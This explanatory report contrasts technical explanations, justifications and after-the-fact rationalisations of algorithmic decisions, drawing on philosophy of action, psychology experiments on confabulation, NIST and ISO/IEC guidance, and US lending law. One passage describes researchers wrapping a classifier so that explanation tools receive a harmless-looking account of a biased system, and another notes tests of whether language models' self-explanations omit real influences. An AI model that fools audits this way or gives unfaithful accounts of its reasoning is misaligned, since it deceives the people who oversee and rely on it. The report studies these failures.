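# Technical explanations and human-style justifications of algorithmic decisions: can a rationale produced afterwards count as a reason?

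## What an explanation, a justification and a reason are

Computer programs make or recommend a growing number of decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends to them, a university admits them, or an employer interviews them. The person a decision is about, the *decision subject*, often wants to know why it went the way it did. They may receive an account of what in the computation produced the result, or a passage of ordinary prose that makes the result look sensible. These are quite different, but people call both explanations, and the wording alone rarely shows which one the reader has.

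The difference matters most when a person or another program writes the rationale after the decision. The rationale may accurately report how the decision was made, or it may be an acceptable-sounding story unrelated to it. Whether it can count as a reason for the decision depends on what a reason is, which philosophers debated in detail in the mid-twentieth century.

### One refused loan, two replies

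*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented loan application as its running example. The applicant earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has recently defaulted twice. A statistical model trained on past borrowers estimates the probability that he will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimated probability is above a fixed cut-off.

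Suppose the bank answers him with a list. The model's average output is 0.4. His low income added 0.2, his two defaults added 0.3, and his stable job took off 0.1:

0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

That is over the cut-off, so he gets no loan. A list like this is a *technical explanation*, an account of which inputs, rules or internal steps produced an output. More exactly it is a *feature attribution*, a set of numbers that divides an output among the inputs that contributed to it. (Software has to estimate these numbers for most modern models, which brings troubles of its own.)

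Or suppose the bank writes in a letter that his income of 900 euros is below the required minimum of 1,200 and that his credit history shows two recent defaults, which together suggest a higher risk of non-repayment than the bank accepts. This is a *narrative rationale*, an ordinary-language account of why an output came about, written the way people explain their own choices.

The two replies do not quite agree, though they appear to give the same information. The letter mentions a minimum income of 1,200 euros, but the scoring procedure has no such minimum, because the bank's cut-off applies to the score. The letter also omits the stable job, which counted in the applicant's favour. Tajouri and colleagues offer the text only as a sample of a format, so it would be unfair to make much of the slip. The minimum income probably appears because loan officers who turn people down can usually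 point to a rule, and the letter is written in their style.

### Explaining a decision and defending it

The applicant may accept every number on the list and still think the bank treated him badly. He may ask who chose the cut-off and why they set it there. To answer him, the bank has to offer a *justification*. A justification consists of considerations that show a decision to be right or acceptable, whether or not they led to it.

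Tajouri and colleagues build their framework on this distinction. They define an explanation as telling someone what happened in the decision process, "factually and historically", to help them understand it. A justification offers reasons that the affected person could find reasonable even if they dislike the result. In their version of the loan example, the bank explains its decision by telling the applicant that his income is too low to cover the monthly instalments safely. It justifies the decision by adding that its credit policy exists to keep people out of debts they cannot afford, that statistical models and regulatory guidelines support the threshold, and that applicants close to the threshold can get other products or a fresh assessment.

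Unlike an explanation, a justification in this sense may appeal to a norm that played no part in the design of the system, provided the outcome complies with it. Tajouri and colleagues see an advantage in this, since the bank or university can pick the norm that its audience is most likely to share. They also recognise that such a justification can hide the real purpose of a decision. In their example, a company's software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood, and the company says that it hires locally to support the local economy and strengthen community ties. Those are decent considerations, but the real purpose may be to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically diverse districts.

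The opposite failure, an accurate explanation that justifies nothing, appears in their study of university admissions in France. The national platform, Parcoursup, matches school-leavers to courses with a well-known algorithm. Technical assistance from the education ministry concentrates on how the algorithm is designed, but rejected applicants mostly want something else. They believe that a good student deserves a place on their chosen course, and neither a correct account of the matching procedure nor an assurance that it is lawful addresses that belief. Regional authorities receive around 23,000 appeals a year.

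So a text can explain a decision, justify it, or do both. The label "narrative rationale" describes the form of a text, not what the text achieves. The bank's letter could be an accurate explanation in prose, a defence of the refusal, or a mixture that the applicant cannot separate.

### Having a reason and acting for it

The word "reason" has two senses that reflect the same distinction. Philosophers call a consideration that counts in favour of a decision a *normative reason*. Two recent defaults are a normative reason to refuse a loan, even if nobody at the bank has noticed them. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which the decider in fact decided. The two can coincide, but they don't always. Tajouri and colleagues cite the head of a French psychology department who considered selection by grades, without regard to applicants' motivation, "more practical and more protective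 for teaching teams". Someone justifying the use of grades would probably have cited academic promise first, rather than the benefits to staff.

Donald Davidson (1963) argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* that a reason is the reason why someone acted only if it caused the action. Most later discussion of acting for a reason starts from this claim. A human loan officer in the model's place might know about the two defaults, believe that defaults make a borrower risky, and want to avoid risky borrowers, yet refuse the loan because she dislikes the applicant's accent. She would have a good reason to refuse, but on Davidson's account she would not be acting for that reason, because it would not have caused her refusal.

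Davidson was arguing against philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, who held that giving a person's reasons is not giving causes. On their view, a reason redescribes the action and places it in a pattern that makes it intelligible. For example, we understand why a driver raised his arm when we learn that he was signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons do this. In his analysis, a reason pairs a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (wanting to avoid risky borrowers) with a belief that this action is of that kind, and the pair shows what the agent saw in the action. But he objected that a reason can make an action just as intelligible when it played no part in producing it. The defaults make the officer's refusal intelligible even if the accent alone caused it. Intelligibility therefore cannot distinguish a reason the officer acted on from one the officer merely had. Davidson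 proposed that causation makes the difference because he saw no other serious candidate, and he acknowledged that his argument rested on this.

Davidson's opponents raised two main objections. The first was that a cause must be distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to do something is conceptually tied to doing it. Davidson answered that the tie holds between our descriptions, and that two events can be distinct however we describe them. The second was that causes require laws, and no strict laws connect reasons to actions. He answered that we can know a stone broke a window without being able to state the law involved, which may concern properties of the stone and the glass that our description doesn't mention.

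Davidson himself raised a harder problem ten years later. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason, and arguably he did not act at all. So a reason must cause an action in the right way, and no account of what that way is has been generally accepted. The example does not undermine the other half of Davidson's claim, that a consideration that had no influence on what someone did was not his reason for doing it, however good a reason it would have been.

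Davidson calls every explanation of an action by the agent's reasons a "rationalization", even when the explanation is true. In ordinary speech the word is a criticism. This report uses *rationalisation* in that critical sense, to mean a reason offered after the fact that makes a decision look sensible but did not lead to it.

A scoring model neither wants nor believes anything in Davidson's sense, so "motivating reason" fits it badly, though what to say about a program that converses is more contentious. The causal condition still applies, since an input that had no effect on the score is not why the bank refused. But an input can contribute to the score without deciding the outcome. Suppose the loan model adds up its shares and the cut-off is 0.55. Without the defaults, the applicant scores 0.5 and gets the loan. With the defaults but no contribution from income, he scores 0.6 and is still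 refused, so the defaults decided the outcome. If the cut-off were 0.45, neither change alone would get him the loan, and he would need both. A letter that lists income and defaults together would mislead him about what to fix in the first case but serve him well in the second. He needs a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of which change in the inputs would have changed the decision.

### Late is not the same as false

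"Post-hoc" has two meanings. In everyday argument, calling a reason post-hoc is an accusation that someone made it up afterwards to fit. Computer scientists use the term in a milder sense. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrast models that a person can read directly with post-hoc explanations, which often come from a separate software tool and describe or imitate an algorithm to give an idea of how it works. Here, as in computer science, a *post-hoc explanation* is one that a separate step produces after the decision, and it may or may not match what produced the decision.

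An explanation can be late and entirely true. Tajouri and colleagues give a scoring rule simple enough to write on a card:

score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

A clerk who has kept the applicant's file can redo this sum a year later and state exactly what each item contributed. An explanation given before the decision can also be false. For example, a bank could announce on its website that it gives great weight to steady employment while using a rule that ignores employment.

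An explanation produced after a decision is risky because it comes from a separate step. For a model too complicated to read, a common method is to fit a simple stand-in to the model's behaviour on cases close to the applicant's and then report the stand-in. Tajouri and colleagues point out that the explanation then describes the stand-in near that one case and not necessarily the logic of the original model. The stand-in may be a good approximation, but someone has to check. A *self-explanation*, a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer, also needs checking, because coming from the same system as the answer does not show that it describes the steps behind the answer. Psychologists have found that people, too, often get the reasons for their own choices wrong.

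### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what actually produced the output, and *plausible* if readers find it convincing. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, illustrates why faithfulness matters with the example of Nora, a job applicant whom a company turns down on an algorithm's recommendation. Nora wants an explanation with a factual foundation, not a "just-so story" that arranges events into an intelligible whole.

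In the loan example, the model might have picked up a correlation between default and the hour at which people submit their forms, and this applicant's score might have risen mainly because he applied at three in the morning. An explanation based on the hour would be faithful, but he would probably take it for a mistake or a joke. A letter about his income and his defaults would satisfy him completely but be wrong about why he was refused. Plausibility depends on what readers already expect from a lender, so asking them whether an explanation makes sense cannot reveal whether it is faithful.

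People can exploit that gap. Phillips and colleagues describe work in which researchers put a wrapper around a classifier. The wrapper left decisions on real cases unchanged but changed the answers to the slightly altered inputs that explanation tools send. Such a tool then returns a harmless-looking account of a system whose actual decisions are biased.

It is hard to say how much an explanation can omit and still be faithful. Phillips and colleagues quote the researcher Adrian Weller, for whom a faithful explanation conveys a true understanding "without hiding important details". He compares this to the instruction to tell the whole truth, and admits that the idea is hard to define. The bank's letter could probably omit the stable job and still explain the refusal faithfully, since the job counted in the applicant's favour. If it omitted the defaults, it would mislead the applicant even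 if every remaining sentence were true.

Tajouri and colleagues define an explanation by what actually happened, but they later judge its success by whether the recipient finds it intelligible, relevant and consistent with his or her expectations. A good rationalisation passes that test easily, so the first definition is preferable.

### The same line in technical standards

Phillips and colleagues draw this separation in a guidance document that proposes four principles. A system should supply some evidence or reasons for its outputs ("explanation"); the intended audience should be able to understand them ("meaningful"); they should correctly reflect why the system generated the output or how it works ("explanation accuracy"); and the system should operate only where its designers meant it to and where it is confident enough ("knowledge limits"). They state explicitly that a system could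 satisfy the first two principles with an untrue explanation, and that the third exists to rule this out. Explanation accuracy is also distinct from the accuracy of the decision. The list may be an exactly correct account of why the loan model scored this man at 0.8 even if the model was mistaken about whether he would have repaid.

The two demands are also in tension. A full account of a model may be accurate but useless to most readers, and making it short and clear can mean leaving out most of the process. Phillips and colleagues think the right balance depends on the audience and the purpose. A tornado warning rightly explains almost nothing, because people need to move. NIST issued the final version in September 2021. It is a reference point for measurement and has no legal force, and Phillips and colleagues expected others to refine it.

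A newer document, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), offers guidance on choosing among methods. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) published the first edition in September 2025. It is a Technical Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard.

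Its contribution to the present question is a pair of definitions in the draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025. A "rationale" for a single decision identifies one or more causes that affected the decision process. A "justification" is information sufficient to choose that decision among the possible ones, with no assumption about which causes were at work. This comes close to Davidson's distinction in a committee's wording. (The terms invite a mix-up: the draft's "rationale" is causal by definition, while a narrative rationale in the sense used above may have no causal link to the decision at all.)

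The draft then defines an "explanation" more loosely than NIST's accuracy principle would allow, as the expression of either a rationale or a justification in a form that humans can understand, and it counts both as "reasons" for a system's behaviour. A bank could therefore explain a refusal by stating considerations sufficient for it, without claiming that they led to it. Yet in the same draft ISO/IEC say that one purpose of explainability is to ensure "that a decision was taken for the right reasons", and only a rationale in their sense can serve that purpose. Definitions will not settle the current dispute over whether a justification might nevertheless be all that anyone is entitled to ask of a machine.

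### Four questions for every case

The following cases range from psychology experiments to cancelled government grants, and the people in them use "reason" and "explanation" in all the senses above. Asking the same four questions about each case lets us compare them.

1. What produced the decision? It may have been a formula, a trained model, a person, or a person leaning on a program's output.
2. What did anyone say about it, and to whom?
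3. How were the two connected? A writer may have worked from a record of the computation, from the inputs and the result alone, or from a general sense of what such decisions usually rest on.
4. What could the audience do with what it heard? A loan applicant who wants to reapply needs to know what to change. If he suspects discrimination he needs to know what moved the score, and a lawyer will want some way to verify it. If he only wants to know whether the refusal was fair, he needs the bank's justification and a chance to argue with it.

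## People explaining their own choices

A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of his accent may sincerely say that his defaults worried her. To detect a sincere but false explanation, an experimenter has to know what caused the choice without relying on the person's account. Psychologists have found two ways to do this. They can vary something across a group of people and see whether it changes their choices, or they can get people to explain a choice they did not make.

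### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a study that philosophers and psychologists still argue about. Interviewers, under the guise of a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the full breakdown from a later paper by Nisbett and Wilson. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, or about 6, 9, 16 and 21 of the 52 people. An even split would have been 13 each.

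The interviewers then asked people why they had chosen as they did, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson give knit, sheerness and weave as examples of reasons for liking stockings that seem sensible, but none of these could have distinguished one pair from another. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it, and most gave a worried glance, as if they had misheard or were dealing with a madman.

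Nisbett and Wilson made this finding by accident while trying, and failing, to influence people with the smell of the garments. They acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, and that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. This supports their view in an odd way, because psychologists guessing at the influences from outside did about as well as the people being influenced.

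In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The eight prompts raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, yet they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

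A student who said the brand came to mind because his mother used it may have been partly right. Perhaps it also came to mind because he had just been thinking about the sea, and neither cause would have been enough alone. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their prompts may often have been necessary for an answer but not sufficient. In that case, the students left out a cause but did not invent one.

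### Guessing at one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this position judge what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs and report that, rather than looking back at what went on in their minds. Some of these ideas about causes are explicit rules, such as stopping because the light changed. Others are unstated assumptions shared within a culture, or patterns that people believe they have noticed in themselves. In one example, a man says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that the people he most dislikes were not there.

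The theory allows for correct answers. A man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the right reason, because the blow was hard to miss and is a common reason to dislike someone. People go wrong when the real influence is easy to overlook or seems too trivial to matter.

Nisbett and Wilson retell an experiment from 1931 in which some people credited a plausible cause instead of the real one. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Slightly less than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some of them a weight twirling on a cord beforehand, a cue he had established was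 no help. All of these people credited the twirling weight, which looked more like the solution, and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

If people are only judging plausibility when they explain a choice, outsiders who didn't make it should be able to give the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. They independently varied whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader expected to meet. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each of these five details had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the application answered the same questions in general terms, such as how a person's good looks would affect their liking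 for her.

The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and the actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers accurately reported what influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows that credentials ought to count. But the observers' guesses were accurate too, correlating 0.98 with the actual effects. Both groups did badly on the other three judgements. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report shows that someone is aware of what influenced her only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

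That is a good test for any explanation of a decision, but this use of it is less secure. The correlations compare group averages for only five details, so a single unusual detail could change them a lot. Averaging also removes the differences between individuals, which is where any private knowledge would show up. Critics who reanalysed the study objected to its statistics and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their mental processes.

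### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stockings study shows that position influenced the group's choices, but statistics cannot identify which people gave a false reason. About 21 people chose the right-hand pair, and perhaps 13 of them would have chosen it anyway. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that used a card trick to expose the error in individual cases.

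1. The experimenter shows the participant two photographs of women's faces. Behind each one is a hidden card with the other face on it.
2. The participant points at the face he or she finds more attractive.
3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden card across, covering the chosen photograph with his sleeve.
4. The participant picks up the card, about two seconds after last seeing the faces, and explains the choice. The face on the card is the one that he or she rejected.

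The results cover 118 of the 120 participants, because the experimenter made a mistake in performing the trick with the other two. Each person judged 15 pairs, and the experimenter made the swap on three of them, for 354 swaps in total. Each person also explained three choices that the experimenter had not swapped. Some people had two seconds to decide, some had five, and others had no time limit.

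Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even those who had unlimited time and dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. After the session, the experimenters asked whether anything had seemed odd and then revealed the trick. People who now claimed to have noticed could sort through the photographs and pick out the swapped ones. With these later reports included, the total was still no more than 26%. Of the people who had missed every swap, 84% said they would notice if somebody did this to them.

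The team compared what people said about swapped choices with what they said about real ones, using raters who did not know which was which. The two sets of explanations were about equally long, detailed, emotional and confident. People were no more likely to laugh or to have nothing to say after a swap. They questioned their own motives more often, but in only 5% of the reports about swapped choices.

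Some explanations were demonstrably false, because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had. A person who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Psychologists call this confabulation, a false account that the speaker believes. It is also a rationalisation, since dark hair cannot have been why he chose a blonde woman. But other people cited a feature that only their original choice had, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a woman who wasn't smiling. Imperfect Cognitions' *Refining our understanding of choice* (2015), a blog post on this research, makes the fair point that an explanation of choice blindness must also account for what these people, and those who spot the swap, get right.

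Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of the results. If false explanations look just like ordinary ones, perhaps the ordinary ones are confabulated too, and their truthfulness has to be proved. They leave this as a possibility, and the comparison gives it little further support. The explanations averaged 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, about one short sentence, so the raters had little text in which to find a difference. A true sentence and a false one can also look alike. And the team could not sort the explanations of real choices into true and false, because nobody had determined in advance what caused those choices.

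The effect has been found with different methods and with things other than photographs of faces. In earlier computer versions, people noticed between 19% and 37% of swaps, and eye-tracking in one of them confirmed that they looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) tested jam and tea, secretly swapping the contents of the containers before a second tasting. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

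Some philosophers think that people's preferences change when they see the swapped card. On this view, a participant who praises the dark hair is telling the truth about what she likes now, and her mistake is to think that she liked it all along. They may be right, but what she said is still not the reason for her original choice.

### Whether the experimenters asked the right question

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, criticised much of this research for testing awareness badly. A study can find people unaware of an influence because the researchers asked them about the wrong thing, and Newell and Shanks think this happened with the stockings. People who chose the right-hand pair may have compared the pairs from left to right. The position of the chosen pair would then be only a by-product of the order in which they inspected the pairs and the way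 they compared them. A woman who chose like that could truthfully deny that she picked the pair for its position. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested something similar, that shoppers tend to hold off choosing until they have seen the other options.

This defends what people denied better than what they asserted, because anyone who praised the weave was citing a difference that did not exist. But on Davidson's analysis, a motivating reason can rest on a false belief. Suppose the last pair looked finer to a woman because it came last, and she chose it because it looked finer. Then "the weave is better" correctly gives her reason for choosing it, even though the claim is false of the stockings. Position explains only why the pair looked finer to her.

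*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings case, similarly argues that sceptics have wrongly expected introspection to reveal the causes of a mental process rather than the process itself. Whether this supports the shoppers' explanations depends on whether they formed the impression before choosing or only when the interviewer asked, and the 1977 data do not settle that. The study with swapped photographs avoids this difficulty, because an impression of the chosen face could not have included the other woman's hair.

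The position effect also varies between studies. Nakajima and colleagues list one replication with mixed results and another, with athletic socks, in which the right-hand bias appeared only under time pressure. A Californian study of supermarket shelves found that shoppers favoured the middle. Nakajima and colleagues' own fieldwork in Japan found a bias to the right, both for chopsticks in a cafeteria and for groceries. Their preferred explanation is handedness. In an earlier experiment, people who had to use their right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost row, while those who had to use their left took 63% from the leftmost. These studies concern what people took, not what they said about it, so they bear on the cause of the bias but don't change the finding that shoppers explained their choices falsely. Still, if reach causes the bias in some shops and order of inspection causes it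 in others, "position" is an imprecise name for what the shoppers failed to report.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied problem-solving by having people think aloud, gave a useful account of when such reports can be trusted. People can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory, and saying it aloud need not change how they think. They can also recall it shortly afterwards, though less completely. They go wrong when asked for information they never attended to, because they have to infer an answer. "Why did you choose that pair?" is such a question if they didn't notice what really influenced them. "What were you thinking as you looked at them?" is much more likely to get an accurate answer.

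Nisbett and Wilson's position is closer to this view than the dispute suggests. They accept that people know what they attended to, felt and intended, and deny only that people can observe the process that links these to a choice. They also limit their claim to questions asked seconds or minutes afterwards, without special preparation, and allow that coaching or interrupting people might produce better answers.

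### Better questions and better memory

Participants in a psychology experiment may keep quiet because they don't want to seem difficult. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking silly. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the card trick had ruled out a similar fear of speaking up. The researchers counted people as having noticed the swap even if they claimed this only after hearing how the trick worked, so it is unlikely that many noticed and still concealed it at the end.

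A more searching test at the moment of the swap would probably have identified more people who noticed it. Johansson and colleagues concede this, and have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them. They wanted to imitate ordinary life, where people have no reason to be suspicious. Sher and Winkielman (2014), replying to Newell and Shanks, agree that evidence for unconscious influence is only as reliable as the measure of awareness, but think the critique understates the amount of evidence.

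In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided participants through describing how they had made the choice. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that we are usually unaware of how we decide but can become aware of it with the right mental effort.

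The 80% figure is good evidence that people retain more about a choice than they offer unprompted, but weaker evidence that they know what caused it. To detect a swap, a person has to remember which face she picked. She could remember that perfectly and still be wrong about what drew her to it, just as a shopper who knows which stockings she chose may not know why. Testing whether people know what caused their choices would require combining the guided interview with a cause that the experimenter controls.

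### Decisions that people have thought through

These experiments establish that people sometimes give fluent, sincere explanations of their own choices that are false. They were not designed to measure how often this happens in daily life, and the choices were unusual. The stockings did not really differ, and choosing one face over another had no consequences for the participants. Participants noticed more of the swapped faces when they had as much time as they wanted, but they still missed most of them. These results fall well short of showing that every reason people give is a rationalisation. Someone who spends a week comparing two job offers and writing down what she likes about each has attended to those considerations one by one, which is the condition under which Ericsson and Simon expect a good report. The considerations may also have influenced her decision, since crossing out the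 lower salary can be part of how she decides.

People who argue that machines should face no stricter standard than humans cite these experiments. Researchers use a similar method to test whether language models' explanations leave out factors that influenced their answers. But how far the comparison between people and machines holds depends on which human decisions are being compared.

Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officers to be reasonably accurate about how much weight they give to different parts of an application. They found some support in studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose stated weights at least partly matched the weights in their actual judgements. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since these people have learned what should count and recite it when asked for their reasons.

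If the officer followed the rule, her explanation is adequate for a refused applicant, since it makes no difference to him whether she knows her reasons by introspection or by remembering the manual. But if his accent decided the matter, she would still have been trained to see the two defaults as the obvious reason to give, and she would probably believe it. Her explanation would read the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the applicant would need notes she made while deciding, or her decisions on many applicants with similar files and different accents.

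## A refused loan: reasons computed from a scoring model

A lender can rerun a scoring model on the same application with a higher income or a longer credit history and see how the score changes, which nobody can do with a loan officer's decision. Lenders in the United States have also had a legal duty since the 1970s to give refused applicants their reasons. Both facts should make a refused loan one of the easier cases, although a lender that can test every detail of a computation may still have several sets of reasons to choose from.

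### What the lender must tell the applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, sex, religion, age and marital status. It also entitles people to a statement of specific reasons when a lender turns them down, closes their account or worsens its terms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the detailed rules, called Regulation B, and an official interpretation of them. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and can either include the reasons or tell the applicant that he may ask for them.

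The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may list only factors that the system scored. It must include every principal reason, even one the applicant will find odd, and the CFPB gives the age of a car as an example. If a person made the decision, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed in the file. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects him, the lender must give him the officer's reasons, even if the model had considered the same facts.

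The law requires a technical explanation but not a justification, or even an account of how a factor counted. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short, and the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lawful notice can therefore consist of four short phrases. Someone who reads "length of residence" and "type of occupation" learns what counted against him, but not how long he would have to stay at his address or whether a different job would be enough.

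The sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* give about this much detail. The one for credit scoring lists "insufficient bank references" and "type of occupation" among the reasons an applicant scored poorly compared with others. Another has a box for income "below our minimum requirement", which is nearly what the bank's letter said in the invented loan example, although the scoring procedure there had no minimum income. A US lender in that position could not tick the box, because choosing "the closest identifiable factor" on the form does not comply with the rule when the real factor is missing. For instance, a lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". The rule therefore excludes one kind of rationalisation, picking the most sensible-sounding reason that is close to the true one.

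### The withdrawn circular

Congress and the regulators wrote these rules long before lenders used machine learning. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addresses lenders whose algorithms are so complex that they cannot accurately identify their reasons for refusing someone. It concludes that these lenders must still give reasons, and that not understanding their own method is no defence. They may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving those reasons.

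The CFPB says in an endnote that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. It does not explain what adequate validation would involve.

The circular also sets out the purposes of the notices. Lenders who know they will have to explain their decisions should be less inclined to discriminate. Applicants can learn what to improve and can correct decisions based on wrong information.

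In a second circular, released in September 2023, the CFPB (2024) considered an algorithm that turns someone down because of his profession. Even if the lender believed that profession affects future earnings, the agency thought "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason to give. It would replace the factor that moved the score with the lender's justification for using that factor. Similarly, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where he shops would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

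The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn together, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which publishes legal guides for consumers' lawyers. The CFPB explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It did not criticise the reasoning of any particular document. The NCLC points out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations still stand, and that a court may still find the withdrawn reasoning persuasive.

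The NCLC is not a neutral party, but it is right about what remains in force. The requirement to describe the factors "actually considered or scored" comes from the official interpretation, and the circular only quoted it. The circular's explicit warning about post-hoc methods is gone, but a court could reach much the same conclusion from the accuracy requirement alone, since a lender that has never checked an approximation has little basis for calling its reasons accurate.

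### Changes in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026 and summarises both rules in *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule issued on 22 April removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice that looks neutral could be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group. The agency now holds that ECOA does not recognise claims based on such effects. This rule took effect on 21 July and did not change the duty to give reasons, which the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists among the surviving provisions.

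Applicants therefore receive the same notice as before but can do less with it. If a notice accurately names a factor that mostly excludes one ethnic group, the amended text would require the applicant to show that the lender intended to treat people differently, perhaps by designing the factor as a proxy for ethnicity. A list of factors is poor evidence of intent. The applicant may still have a claim under state law or, if the loan is a mortgage, under the Fair Housing Act. The rule of 1 May removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, so outsiders will find it harder to compare stated reasons across many refusals, which is one of the few ways to detect a false reason.

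Two lawsuits challenge the April rule, but neither seems likely to change the notice requirement, which the rule left alone. The first was filed on 27 May. Its plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the parties will be filing arguments until January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

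Colorado will soon add a different kind of disclosure. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Someone could find a wrong entry this way without learning whether it affected the decision. (European law has its own right to an explanation, which works differently.)

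### Reasons from a scorecard

The official interpretation describes two acceptable methods for finding the principal reasons, but does not require any particular one. Both suit a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants, and give the largest shortfalls as the reasons.

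The choice can matter. Here is an invented scorecard in which more points are better:

| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 30 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 50 |
| Average of all applicants | 50 | 55 |

Compared with the average for applicants who barely passed, he is 5 points short on income and 20 short on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. Compared with the average for all applicants, he is 30 short on income and 25 short on credit history, so income is the main reason. Both answers are correct, and neither is an approximation. They differ because they compare him with different groups, and Regulation B permits either comparison.

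On a scorecard, the points for one factor do not depend on the other factors. In many machine-learning models, a factor's effect depends on the others, so the lender also has to decide how to divide an effect that two factors produced together.

### Dividing a joint effect

Suppose a model assigns risk points, and the lender refuses anyone with 25 or more. The baseline applicant has an adequate income and a long credit history, and scores 0 points.

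| Low income | Short credit history | Risk points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 0 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 10 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | Refuse |

Our applicant has a low income and a short history, so he has 30 points. Ten come from his short history alone, and the model adds the other 20 only when both factors are present.

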